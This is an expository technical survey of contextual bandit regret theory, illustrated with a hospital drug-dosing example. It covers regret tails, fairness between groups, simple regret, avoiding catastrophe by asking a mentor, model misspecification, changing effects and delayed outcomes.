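The design gives up logarithmic regret on easy problems. In *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design for Online Learning*, a shorter version of the work, Simchi-Levi and colleagues note that with two actions the system alternates between them for on the order of √T rounds, whatever the outcomes. With the margins above, the 70% and 60% doses would produce a regret of about 130 over 10,000 patients and 1,800 over a million, compared with lower bounds of 41 and 61. If the inferior dose worked for only 1% of patients, the system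 would still give it to about 215 of the first 10,000, while Lai and Robbins's lower bound is about 8. So the design guards against an unlucky run by giving more patients a dose that already has strong evidence against it. A hospital might accept this if both doses were reasonable, but not if one of them could kill.

Simchi-Levi and colleagues tested the effect of the extra exploration in 5,000 simulated runs of 500 rounds each, with two actions whose mean rewards were 0.2 and 0.8. Always taking the better action earns 400 on average. Standard UCB with a small margin averaged 350, and some of its runs clustered around 100, the average total for always taking the worse action. The new version averaged 393 at its best setting, with almost no very bad runs. With a larger margin, standard UCB averaged nearly as much, 390. In a second test with four actions, the new version's average ranged from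 310 to 371 depending on the setting, so it still needs careful tuning.

A hospital can accept higher expected regret to make very large regret less likely. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) derives the best possible tradeoff. If the hospital knows T in advance and allows expected regret on each fixed problem to grow like T^β, the probability of a much larger regret can fall like exp(−T^β), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. If it doesn't know T in advance, the probability of regret above x can fall only like exp(−x^β).

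*Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) extends the analysis of heavy tails to many more kinds of reward. *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) lets the user set a budget for forced exploration, and the budget's growth determines how quickly the probability of large regret falls. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) counts only shortfalls below a reward level that the user considers good enough. If some action reaches that level, the paper's algorithm has a light-tailed bound that doesn't get worse as T increases.

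### Are there light tails with contexts?

Nearly all of this research leaves out patients' features. The main exception is a theorem in Simchi-Levi and colleagues' 2022 paper, which proves that light tails are possible with contexts. It covers the linear model that OFUL uses, in which the available actions and their features may change every round. Expected regret keeps the √T rate but has an extra factor of √d ln T compared with OFUL. The probability bound contains the factor (T/d)^(2d+1). With 117 weights and η = 1, the bound on the probability of losing every possible success stays above 1 until there are about 80 trillion patients, so a hospital cannot use it.

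OFUL itself offers a less demanding kind of protection, because its regret bound barely depends on δ, the probability that the bound fails. In the dosing example, lowering δ from 5% to one in a trillion raises the bound by only about 4%. *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling* (2026) proves a similar result for a version of Thompson sampling that favours optimistic draws. In linear problems, with suitable tuning, the algorithm's regret is of order d√T with high probability, and the bound depends only logarithmically on the failure probability.

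These bounds hold only if the system explores as much as the proof requires. In the dosing example, the proof requires so much exploration that anyone who deploys OFUL will be tempted to shrink its radius. Shrinking it may well improve average results, but the guarantee against unlucky runs then no longer applies.

### Who bears the regret

A total also hides how regret is divided between groups. A total regret of 200 over 10,000 patients is 0.02 per patient if it is spread evenly, but if it all falls on a minority of 500, it is 0.4 for each of them.

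Small groups tend to lose more per person even if the system applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose the system learns about two groups separately, with a regret bound of 2√n for a group of n patients. The bound is 195 for 9,500 patients, or 0.02 per patient. It is 45 for 500 patients, or 0.09 per patient, because the regret from learning is spread over fewer people.

OFUL's limit on squared losses gives some protection here too. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a group of n patients can lose at most √(n/T) times the bound for all T patients. If the total bound of 200 came from this proof, any group of 500 could lose at most about 45 altogether. This holds for every group at once, including groups the hospital defines only afterwards. EXP4's bound on the expected total implies no comparable limit.

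A minority can be worse off sharing a system with the majority, even though the system then has more data. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) shows this with an example in which a system directs drivers over one of two bridges.

- The majority, 95% of drivers, can use only the top bridge.
- The minority is the other 5%. Of these drivers, 95% can use only the bottom bridge, and the remaining 5% can use either.

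Only drivers with a choice of bridge can incur regret. All of them belong to the minority, and there are about 25 among 10,000 drivers. Suppose the top bridge is slightly better and the system uses LinUCB, a close relative of OFUL. By the end, at least 9,500 drivers have crossed the top bridge and roughly 500 the bottom one. The smallest margin the theorem allows is then about 0.06 for the top bridge and 0.27 for the bottom one. Because the bottom bridge has the larger margin and is only slightly worse, the system sends drivers with a choice over it to learn more about it.

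If the system served only the minority, it would have far more data on the bottom bridge than on the top one. It would then send those same drivers over the top bridge, which is better for them. The minority's expected regret would stay below a constant, whereas with the majority present it is at least of order √T. If the bottom bridge is slightly better instead, the majority's presence helps the minority. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always come close to the lower of the minority's regrets with and without the majority, because the bridges differ by only 1/√T, too little to tell reliably in time which is better.

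The losses in this example are tiny. With 10,000 drivers, the 25 lose at most 0.01 each, or 0.25 in total. The example proves that additional data can hurt a minority, but not that the harm is large in practice. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) calls a counterexample of this kind "somewhat pathological", because the effect disappears if one holds the problem fixed and lets T grow without limit. This is a fair mathematical point, but a hospital has a finite number of patients and never reaches that limit.

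Raghavan and colleagues also show that the problem goes away if small random variations affect every feature of every action, because ordinary decisions then produce varied data. When regret is averaged over a known prior, a greedy system that updates in batches does almost as well for the minority under this condition as any algorithm could, with or without the majority's data. The dosing model with separate weights for each dose doesn't meet the condition, because each dose's features for the other two doses are always zero, however much patients vary.

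### When people compete for one place

Fairness raises a different problem when the actions are people. Suppose a public service has one training place a week and must choose among several applicants. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) requires that the system give one applicant a higher chance of selection than another only if that applicant's expected reward is truly higher. This must hold with high probability, even while the system is still learning who is better.

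A fair algorithm has to give two applicants equal chances until it can prove that one is better. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) describes this as certifying optimality. Optimistic algorithms routinely break this rule because they favour the applicants they are most uncertain about.

The requirement spreads through chains of overlapping intervals. Suppose the system estimates the chance that each of three applicants will complete the training:

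| Applicant | Estimate | Confidence interval | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 1/3 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.65 | 1/3 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 1/3 |

A is certainly better than C. But B might be as good as A, and C might be as good as B, so all three must have the same chance of being chosen. If the estimates are right, the expected loss in this round is (0 + 0.15 + 0.30)/3 = 0.15, whereas always choosing A would lose nothing.

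Joseph and colleagues prove that fair learning can have much higher regret than ordinary learning. For some classes of reward functions, the gap is exponential in the worst case. They also show that any fair contextual algorithm can be converted into a "Knows What It Knows" learner, which must either predict accurately or signal that it can't, and that any such learner can be converted into a fair algorithm. For linear rewards, their fair algorithm's regret grows only polynomially with the number of weights.

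*Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) measures more precisely how much a fairness requirement increases regret for a class of linear problems. The paper's fair algorithm has regret of order log²T, and no equally fair algorithm can achieve a lower order. Without the fairness requirement, the corresponding lower bound is of order log T. At T = 10,000, the two rates differ by a factor of about 9, ignoring constants.

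Another kind of fairness requires the system to treat similar people similarly. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (2026) proves a sublinear bound under such a condition and splits it into the regret of ordinary learning and the regret added by fairness. This kind of fairness suits the dosing system better, because patients who receive different doses don't compete with each other. Neither requirement ensures that a minority bears only its share of the exploration, so a hospital that cares about this has to measure losses for each group separately.

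### The policy that remains at the end

Some hospitals would use a bandit algorithm only for a trial and then treat all later patients with one fixed policy. Simple regret measures the expected loss per later patient: the expected reward of the best policy in the class minus that of the policy chosen at the end of the trial. It excludes losses during the trial. The regret discussed so far, which counts only those losses, is called cumulative regret to distinguish it from simple regret.

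Low cumulative regret gives only limited assurance about the final policy. If 10,000 patients come from one stable population and total regret is 200, the policies used during the trial had an average regret of 0.02 per patient. The final policy could still be much worse than that average. A policy chosen at random from the 10,000 used, one for each patient, would have an expected regret of 0.02 per patient.

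Krishnamurthy, Athey and colleagues (2023), in *Proportional Response*, prove that an algorithm can't achieve the best possible simple regret and the best possible cumulative regret together. Their algorithm, RAPR, has a setting ω between 1 and the number of actions K. When the best action is clearly better than the second best for every patient, and the trial is long enough, RAPR's guarantee for simple regret is smaller than the best worst-case rate by a factor of about √ω, but its guarantee for cumulative regret is larger by the same factor. They also prove that, on problems where the best action leads by 0.24, any algorithm that improves simple regret by √ω must have cumulative regret at least of order √ω times the best worst-case rate.

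The conflict comes from the data each task needs. To judge a policy, the system needs outcomes from patients who received the dose the policy recommends. Krishnamurthy and colleagues measure how scarce these outcomes are with the cover, which is the average of 1/p, where p is the probability that the system gives a patient the recommended dose. When the cover is high, estimates of the policy's value can be very noisy. If the system picks evenly among four doses, the cover is 4. If it wrongly gives a patient group's best dose SquareCB's minimum probability of 3.2%, the cover for that group is about 31. RAPR therefore keeps a set of plausible doses for each patient and spreads its choices among them, even when one dose already looks best.

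With four actions and ω = 4, and ignoring constants, a hospital could halve simple regret from 0.02 to 0.01 by letting cumulative regret double from 200 to 400. Patients in the trial bear the 200 additional lost successes. Later patients take none of that risk, and their chance of success rises by 0.01 on average, so it takes 20,000 of them to make up for the loss.

Simple regret is also an average over the population. A final policy with a simple regret of 0.01 may lose 0.2 for each patient in a group that makes up 5% of the population, and nothing for anyone else. Once the hospital stops updating the policy, every new patient in that group has the same expected loss.

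## Errors that cannot be repaired

Regret is a sum, so a system can make up for a bad decision with good ones later. That is reasonable when the bad decision loses a success, but not when it causes a death. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) call any irreparable harm a catastrophe, including a serious medical error. They point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that no single mistake does too much harm.

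### Where the proofs assume repair

Assuming that rewards are bounded is one way of assuming that errors can be repaired. EXP4's regret bound of 743 for 10,000 patients assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1. A hospital could count a death as 1,000 failed treatments, but losses would then range up to 1,000 and the bound would rise to 743,000, the equivalent of 743 deaths. Giving deaths more weight therefore doesn't lower the number of deaths the bound permits.

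Another form is that every round starts afresh, with the comparator facing the same patients and options as the system, whatever happened before. If a fatal overdose leads the hospital to close its clinic, the patients who then go untreated add nothing to regret, like those who missed out on a withdrawn dose in the earlier example.

Even when neither problem arises, total regret can be small while the risk of a death is large. Suppose each of 1,000 patients independently has a 0.1% chance of a fatal bleed that the best policy would have avoided, and a death counts as a loss of 1. The expected regret is only 1, far below the 63 that the illustrative bound of 2√T allows. But the chance that nobody dies this way is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

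Posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, described this problem early on for bandits. They note that ordinary regret bounds grow with the largest possible loss, so they are useless when a catastrophe is, say, 10²⁰ times worse than an ordinary failure. The posts assume that the learner can test some decisions without carrying them out, for example in simulation, and that at least one action is always safe. Regret and the number of tests can then both grow as slowly as T^(5/6), however large the loss from a catastrophe. But the learner also needs advance estimates of how often to check for danger, which would be hard to get.

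### Multiplying chances instead of adding losses

Plaut and colleagues change the objective. The payoff μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs of all rounds gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The comparator is a mentor, such as an experienced doctor, and regret is

Σ log μₜ(mentor's action) − Σ log μₜ(system's action).

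If this regret is 0.01, the system's chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−0.01) times the mentor's, or about 99% of it. If the regret is 1, as in the example with 1,000 patients, the system's chance is about 37% of the mentor's. Sublinear regret is therefore not enough, and the total has to tend to zero as T grows. This is possible because the system knows T in advance and can be more careful from the start when it expects more patients, even though the total for a given run can only rise as patients arrive, at least if the mentor's choices are the best possible.

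The system never observes the payoffs. For example, a hospital sees whether a patient died, but not how likely the death was. The system gets feedback only by asking the mentor, who shows it which action to take for the current patient. Because the system then takes that action, it can have zero regret by asking every time. Plaut and colleagues therefore also require that the share of rounds in which it asks tend to zero.

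### Why occasional questions can fail

In general, no system can meet both requirements. Suppose a single number between 0 and 1 describes each patient, all values are equally likely, and there are two doses. The range is divided into 100,000 narrow sections. In each section, one dose carries no risk and the other carries a 0.00025% risk of catastrophe on average. A separate coin toss for each section decides which dose is safe, and only the mentor knows the results.

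A system that treats a million patients and asks its mentor 10,000 questions can learn the safe dose in at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so about 450,000 patients receive the wrong dose. Their risks add up to about 1.1, which leaves the system a 32% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 100% for the mentor.

With 100 million patients, 100,000 questions and about 3.2 million sections, the system's chance of avoiding catastrophe drops to about 2%. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's number of questions Q grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, its worst-case regret is at least of order √(T/Q). On the worst problems, that chance then tends to zero, even if the mentor never makes a mistake.

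The construction needs a mentor whose rule can switch between the doses any number of times as the horizon grows. Real clinical rules are usually simpler.

### When the system can stop asking

Plaut and colleagues show that the system can learn if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is not too complex. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of patients for whom the class contains every possible combination of decisions. A finite VC dimension is enough if patients are not too concentrated on a few unusual cases. If an opponent can choose the patients freely, the class must instead have a finite Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes such an opponent can force on the best possible learner.

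With two doses to choose from, their algorithm treats each patient as follows:

1. It proposes a dose using Hedge, a standard method that puts more weight on policies that have agreed with the mentor.
2. With a small probability, it asks the mentor regardless of the proposal and updates the weights.
3. It looks for the most similar earlier patient for whom the mentor chose the proposed dose. If even that patient is too different, it asks the mentor.
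4. If it has not asked, it gives the proposed dose.

Hedge limits how often the system disagrees with the mentor, and the comparison with earlier patients limits the risk from each disagreement. With one feature and a million patients, ignoring constants and logarithms, the system disagrees about 100 times, and each disagreement adds at most about 0.0001 to the risk of catastrophe. The total added risk is at most about 0.01, so the system's chance of avoiding catastrophe is at least about 99% of the mentor's.

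For n features, regret is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T, and the number of questions is at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms. The table shows the bound on the number of questions with all constants set to 1.

| Features | Questions in 10,000 patients | Questions in 1,000,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,200 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 250,000 |
| 39 | 9,400 | 920,000 |

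With the 39 features of the dosing example, the system would ask about nearly everyone. The regret bound doesn't help either, because its logarithm outweighs the other factor at first, so the bound rises with the number of patients until there are about 2 × 10³⁴ of them. With more than two actions, the system runs one copy of the algorithm per action, which multiplies both bounds by the number of actions.

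### Does advice carry over to similar patients?

The algorithm depends on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Let π(x) be the mentor's action for patient x. For any two patients x and x′, the assumption is

|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′,

for some constant L. In other words, if the mentor's advice for one patient is applied to a similar patient, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes little.

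Suppose a doctor recommends the high dose for one patient. The next patient has almost the same age, weight and kidney function, but also takes an antibiotic that raises the risk of a fatal bleed on the high dose to 5%. The doctor would choose a safe low dose, so reusing the earlier advice adds 0.05 to the risk. If the records include the antibiotic as a 0-or-1 feature, the two patients are at least 1 apart, and the assumption holds for this pair with L = 0.05. If the records leave it out, the distance between the patients may be zero, in which case no value of L is large enough. The system would then treat the second patient as familiar and wouldn't ask the doctor.

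The algorithm can also miss differences that are recorded. With 39 features and 10,000 patients, it treats two patients as too different only if the distance between them is more than 0.79. If every feature is scaled from 0 to 1, a patient with healthy kidneys, scored 1.0, counts as similar to an otherwise identical patient scored 0.3. The guarantee accounts for this by assuming that such a difference changes the risk by at most 0.7 × L, but a doctor would not consider the two patients interchangeable.

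Plaut and colleagues say that the system doesn't need to be given L or a way to encode patients, only a way to measure the distance to the nearest earlier case. That distance must reflect danger, however, and they prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Suppose the mentor gives one of two doses to patients whose clotting score falls within a single interval and the other dose to everyone else, and any mistake is certainly fatal. This class of policies is very simple. Yet every system whose rate of consulting the mentor tends to zero has unbounded regret, because the interval may be so narrow that the system never consults the mentor about anyone inside it.

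### When a mistake changes what comes next

The model so far covers avoiding catastrophe but no other reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) extends it to decisions that affect later situations, such as weekly dose adjustments. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing shows in advance which is which, so a system that can't ask for help has to guess.

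Many earlier papers avoided the problem by comparing the system with a reference policy in the situations the system had already reached. If an overdose in the first week permanently disables a patient and no later dose can improve the outcome, the system has no further regret by this measure. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the system's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so a system that goes wrong at the first step in "Heaven or Hell" has a regret of T − 1.

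This regret combines the loss from reaching worse situations than the mentor and the loss from choosing worse actions in the situations reached. One departure from the mentor can affect all T rounds, so regret is at most T + 1 times the regret for avoiding catastrophe, where "catastrophe" now means ending up on a different path from the mentor's.

The catastrophe bound has to tend to zero because multiplying a constant bound by T + 1 would give a linear regret bound. With the paper's version of the algorithm, the catastrophe bound falls like T^(−1/(2n+2)), so regret and the number of questions both grow at most like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithms. For two features (n = 2), this rate is T^(5/6).

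The paper claims the first sublinear regret guarantee for irreversible problems with infinitely many possible situations, but describes its algorithm as not ready for practical use. The bounds are barely sublinear when there are many features, and the method requires heavy computation and exact distances between situations. Starting with a set of past cases, such as a hospital's records, could greatly reduce the number of questions, but the theory doesn't yet cover this.

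### Learning from advice and outcomes together

*MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that needs far fewer questions because it also learns from rewards and assumes a linear model. Like OFUL, the system picks the dose with the highest optimistic reward, but it hands the decision to an expert if that dose's optimality certificate is Δ or more. As long as the confidence sets contain the true rewards, the doses it gives on its own are at most Δ worse than the best dose.

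When a doctor overrode OFUL because of a wide certificate, the system learned nothing about the dose it had proposed. MixUCB avoids this by treating the expert's choice as evidence. It assumes that the expert picks each dose with a probability proportional to exp(α × expected reward), where a higher α means better judgement. A doctor's choice of the low dose therefore suggests that the low dose is better, even if the system never observes the patient's outcome.

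The number of questions is at most 10βd/Δ², where β, the size of the confidence sets, is of order d log T. The table uses β = d ln T for 20,000 patients.

| Model | Δ | Bound on questions |
|---|---|---|
| One success rate per dose (d = 3) | 0.4 | 5,600 |
| Three doses with 39 features each (d = 117) | 0.4 | 8.5 million |
| One success rate per dose (d = 3) | 0.002 | 220 million |

Only the first bound is below the number of patients. The last row shows why MixUCB is unsuited to rare catastrophes. Su and colleagues call the system's own actions safe based on their expected reward, which must lie between 0 and 1. If a fatal bleed counts as a loss of 1 and happens to one patient in 500, it lowers the expected reward by only 0.002, so the system has to be extremely certain before it can rule out such a risk.

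With the best choice of Δ, regret is of order (cd²T²)^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, where c is the average loss from the expert's own mistakes. This is no worse than the usual d√T if c is at most of order d/√T.

However, the paper's formula for c is too optimistic. If two doses work for 70% and 50% of patients and α is 10, the expert chooses the worse dose 12% of the time and loses 0.024 successes per patient on average. The formula limits this loss to 0.0006. It is wrong because it treats the largest possible difference between two doses as the worst case, when experts are far more likely to confuse doses with similar success rates. The regret theorem still holds if a hospital uses the true value of c.

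Su and colleagues tested three kinds of feedback over 300 rounds: the expert's choice alone, the choice with its outcome, and the rewards of all actions. On artificial data, the first version stopped asking the expert after about 100 rounds and the others after fewer than 30. The first two earned less total reward than a system that never asked, because their simulated expert often chose badly. They did better on heart disease and medical image data, but the expert in those tests was always correct, which no real doctor could be.

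### Acting without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers a system that cannot ask anyone for help. For each patient, it can follow an existing dosing policy or abstain. Abstaining always earns zero reward. Following the policy has an expected reward of at most 1, with no limit on the loss.

A patient's distance from a typical patient measures how unusual that patient is. If this distance has an infinite average and the reward falls steadily with distance, a system that always follows the policy for its first patient has infinite expected regret. Most bandit algorithms do this when they begin by trying every action once.

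Caution alone doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose all 10,000 patients are at a distance of 10,000 from the typical patient, and the policy may have a reward of either 1 for all of them or −9,999 for all of them. The system may lose 9,999 if it tries the policy once and may miss 10,000 successes if it never does, so its worst-case regret is proportional to T either way.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm therefore abstains for any patient whose distance is more than about ln T, or 9.2 for 10,000 patients. It divides the remaining patients into small groups with similar features and follows the policy in each group until the data show that the average reward is negative. For n features, regret is of order

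T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (share of patients farther away than ln T).

This is sublinear under the following conditions:

- The system can always abstain, and abstaining always has a reward of zero.
- The policy is beneficial for the typical patient, and the system knows who counts as typical.
- The policy's expected reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the system knows L.
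- The noise in the rewards is sub-Gaussian with a known constant.
- Patients are independent draws from one distribution, which doesn't change with T.

A system with sublinear regret can still abstain often. If the share of patients beyond distance r is 1/r, it abstains for about 11% of 10,000 patients and 7% of a million.

The algorithm also protects patients near the typical one less well than its name suggests. Suppose there are two normally distributed features, L = 1, a noise constant of 1/2 and 10,000 patients, and the policy has an average reward of −1 in one of the small groups. With the standard constant in the confidence margin, the system needs about 28 patients from that group before it stops following the policy. But the group has to be at least 1 away from the typical patient, and groups that far away contain about ten patients or fewer on average, so the system would follow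 the harmful policy for all of them.

Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that an error in their model is irreparable only for a fixed T. A loss of 10,000 equals all the possible successes among 10,000 patients, but only 1% of those among a million. A patient's death differs from such an error because it is just as serious however many people the hospital treats afterwards.

### When help or inaction isn't safe

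All these guarantees rely on a mentor or on a safe way to do nothing. Liaw and Plaut object that it may be impractical to give every AI system a human supervisor as the number of systems grows, and that a system may have to act before help arrives.

The objection is weaker for starting doses than for a fleet of self-driving cars, because doctors already choose the doses. If the system asks a doctor about 9,400 of 10,000 patients, the hospital needs no more doctors than before. But the hospital also gains little from the system, and the doctors have to remain able to take over at any time.

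A mentor's mistakes are harder to deal with. Suppose a doctor's choices carry a 0.01% risk of a fatal bleed per patient. The chance that none of 10,000 patients has a fatal bleed is only 37%, and a system with zero regret would do no better. Plaut and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper on avoiding catastrophe that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that an application without one should perhaps not go ahead. This doctor is almost always safe for any one patient, but not across all 10,000. The theory also requires the mentor to follow one fixed policy based on the recorded features, whereas a hospital has several doctors who may disagree and who notice things the records leave out.

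Abstaining can also be dangerous. A self-driving car can't do nothing on a motorway, and a patient who gets no blood thinner may have a stroke. A hospital could measure every reward relative to "no dose", so that abstaining scores zero by definition. But preventing a fatal stroke would then count as a gain as large as the loss from causing a fatal bleed, which conflicts with Liaw and Plaut's assumption that only losses can be very large. Abstaining is much safer if it means referring the patient to a doctor, but the system then relies on a mentor again.

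## When the assumptions behind the bound fail

A system such as MixUCB uses a model of the rewards to decide when to ask a doctor. If the model is wrong, the system may be confident about the patients it should hand over. Ordinary regret bounds also assume that the model is correct, that doses keep working as they did, that the system observes every outcome, that one patient's treatment doesn't affect the next patient, and that the recorded reward measures what the hospital cares about. Some failures of these assumptions add a term to the bound, while others leave it valid even though patients do worse.

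### A model that is slightly wrong

Suppose the best linear model predicts every dose's chance of success only to within ε. Least squares can magnify this error. After t patients, the model's errors can shift the prediction for a feature list φ by up to ε√t × w, where w is the earlier measure of how poorly the data cover φ. If the evidence is spread evenly over d directions, w is about √(d/t), so the shift can reach ε√d. With 117 weights, an error of 0.02 can shift a prediction by as much as 0.22.

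Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, prove a regret bound for a fixed list of K actions. Its order is

√(dT log(KT)) + ε√d T log T.

The second term grows at least in proportion to T, so learning never removes it. The factor √d is unavoidable in general. To show this, Lattimore and colleagues use a very long list of actions whose feature lists are almost at right angles to one another. One action is good and the others earn nothing. Whichever action is the good one, some linear model fits all the rewards to within ε, so the features give no useful hint and the system has to try the actions one by one. The resulting lower bound is

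ε × min(T, (K − 1)/2) × √((d − 1)/(8 ln K)).

If there are at least twice as many actions as rounds, this lower bound grows almost in proportion to T. With three doses and 117 weights, it is less than 4ε in total, so it does not rule out a better guarantee.

SquareCB provides one. The inequality that limits its loss on each patient holds whatever the true rewards are. The proof needed a correct model only to limit the sum of squared prediction errors to E. Many regression methods also guarantee that their squared errors in predicting the observed rewards exceed those of the best model in the class by at most E. The noise adds the same amount to both on average, so the squared errors relative to the true chances of success add up to at most E + ε²T. Putting this in place of E gives

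expected regret ≤ √(2KT(E + ε²T)) ≤ √(2KTE) + √(2K) εT.

With three doses, √(2K) is about 2.4, compared with 10.8 for √d. If ε is 0.02, the bound for 20,000 patients rises only from about 8,490 to 8,540. With 100 million patients, the bound allows a loss of 0.05 per patient instead of 0.01, and the allowed loss per patient never falls below 0.049, no matter how many more patients arrive.

This calculation assumes that the hospital knows ε and sets the amount of exploration accordingly. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement. Its method runs several copies of the algorithm, each with a different guess for ε, and a master algorithm learns which copy to follow. Its bound also uses a less strict measure of error, the root mean square over the patients who arrive. A model that is wrong by 0.2 for 1% of patients and exact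 for the rest has an ε of 0.2 in the worst case but only 0.02 by this measure.

OFUL has no such protection. Lattimore and colleagues construct a problem with two weights in which the early patients' features are so small that the model's error outweighs the signal, and least squares learns both weights with the wrong sign. Each later patient can receive a treatment worth 0.5 or an alternative worth 0. Once OFUL is confident in its estimates, it always picks the alternative and learns nothing from the results. With ε = 0.1 and a million patients, it loses about 250,000 successes. A smaller ε delays the failure, but over a long enough horizon OFUL still loses a quarter of a success per patient. (The paper gives a loss of T/2, but its own numbers lead to T/4.) Widening the confidence intervals to allow for model error fixes the problem if the hospital knows ε. Similarly, when bandit algorithms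 are tuned for the lowest expected regret, even a slight error in the assumed reward distribution can make their regret grow much faster.

EXP4 and the algorithms of Dudik and colleagues don't model rewards, so their regret bounds don't depend on a correct reward model. However, these bounds measure regret only against the best policy on a given list.

### Doses whose effects change

The linear model also assumes that the weights θ stay the same. If bacteria or treatment habits change, the fair comparator is the best dose for each patient under the weights at that time. Theorists call regret against this comparator dynamic regret. Its bounds depend on the total change P, the sum of the distances between each round's weights and the next round's.

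*Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) treats changes in the weights as model error. The method divides the patients into blocks and restarts the algorithm at the start of each. Within a block, the weights can't move further than that block's share of P. If each feature list has a norm of at most 1, treating the weights as fixed within the block therefore adds an error of at most that amount.

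To see the tradeoff, suppose an algorithm's regret over a block of n patients is at most 2√n + 2nε. Adding up the T/n blocks gives

2T/√n + 2nP.

Short blocks waste effort on relearning, and long blocks rely on outdated results. The best length is (T/2P)^(2/3), which makes the total about 3.8 × T^(2/3) P^(1/3). For 10,000 patients, ignoring rounding:

| Total change P | Best block length | Bound on regret |
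|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6,300 | 378 |
| 0.1 | 1,357 | 814 |
| 1 | 292 | 1,754 |
| 10 | 63 | 3,780 |

The bound is sublinear if P grows more slowly than T. If the weights move by 0.001 with every patient, the bound is 0.38 per patient at any horizon.

With the dimension d included, Hu and colleagues prove a bound of order d√T + d^(5/6) T^(2/3) P^(1/3), ignoring logarithms. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) shows that every algorithm has regret of at least order d^(2/3) T^(2/3) P^(1/3) on some problem, so only the power of d in Hu and colleagues' bound could still improve. The hospital has to know P in advance to choose the block length itself. If it doesn't, a second bandit algorithm can choose the block length, but this typically adds a term of order T^(3/4) to the bound.

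*Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments* (2019) points out that a measure like P covers both gradual and sudden change. P also counts movement in every direction. If a dose works less well each winter and recovers each summer, P grows in proportion to T, although nothing changes in the long run. If a hospital records the season as a feature, the weights may not move at all.

### When different patients arrive

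The patient population can change even when the effect of each dose on a given patient does not. For example, a hospital might open a clinic for older people, raising the average age of its patients by 20 years. OFUL's bound still holds after such a change, but bounds that assume a stable population, such as FALCON's, no longer apply.

Even for OFUL, this reassurance holds only if the model is correct. The model that is wrong by 0.2 for 1% of patients has a root-mean-square error of 0.02. If that group grows to half of all patients, the error rises to 0.14, even though every dose works exactly as before.

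Unrecorded features can make the two kinds of change look alike. In the earlier example with unrecorded frailty, the medium dose worked for 70% of robust patients and 40% of frail ones. If the share of frail patients rises from 20% to 60%, the dose's success rate falls from 64% to 52%. The drug has not changed, but the recorded data look as if the weights have moved, so the bound has to include P.

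Das, Radji and colleagues (2026) study shifts in contexts alone in *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation*. They assume that each action has the same average effect in every context, so a shift changes only the noise. Their bound is of order d√(κT), where κ is the ratio of the largest noise variance to the smallest, so it doubles when κ rises from 1 to 4. The assumption may suit a trial that looks for one best treatment, but it rules out the differences between patients that justify individual dosing.

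### Outcomes that arrive late or never

It may take three months to find out whether a blood thinner worked. Meanwhile, the system has to treat new patients without that result. Levy, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation*, prove that a version of EXP4 has an expected regret of at most

ln N/η + ηKT + 2ηD,

where D is the sum of all delays, counted in rounds. With the best choice of η, this is of order √(KT log N) + √(D log N), and no algorithm can achieve a better order. For 4 actions, 1,000 policies and 10,000 patients, the bound is about 1,050 without delay. It rises to about 2,570 if each outcome arrives ten patients late and to 7,130 if each arrives 90 patients late.

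A delay of a single round can make SquareCB's regret grow in proportion to T. Levy and colleagues show this with a regression method that predicts perfectly when each outcome arrives at once, but changes its predictions so much from round to round that the previous round's version is useless. Their own guarantee for SquareCB under delay therefore requires predictions that change slowly.

Delay adds less regret if delays are random and unrelated to outcomes. For linear rewards and a fixed list of actions, *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) shows that such delays add regret only on the order of the longest mean delay of any action. If that is 90 patients, the extra loss is on the order of 90 successes, whatever the number of weights. If the delay depends on the outcome, the extra term can be larger by a factor of √d, which the paper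 proves is unavoidable.

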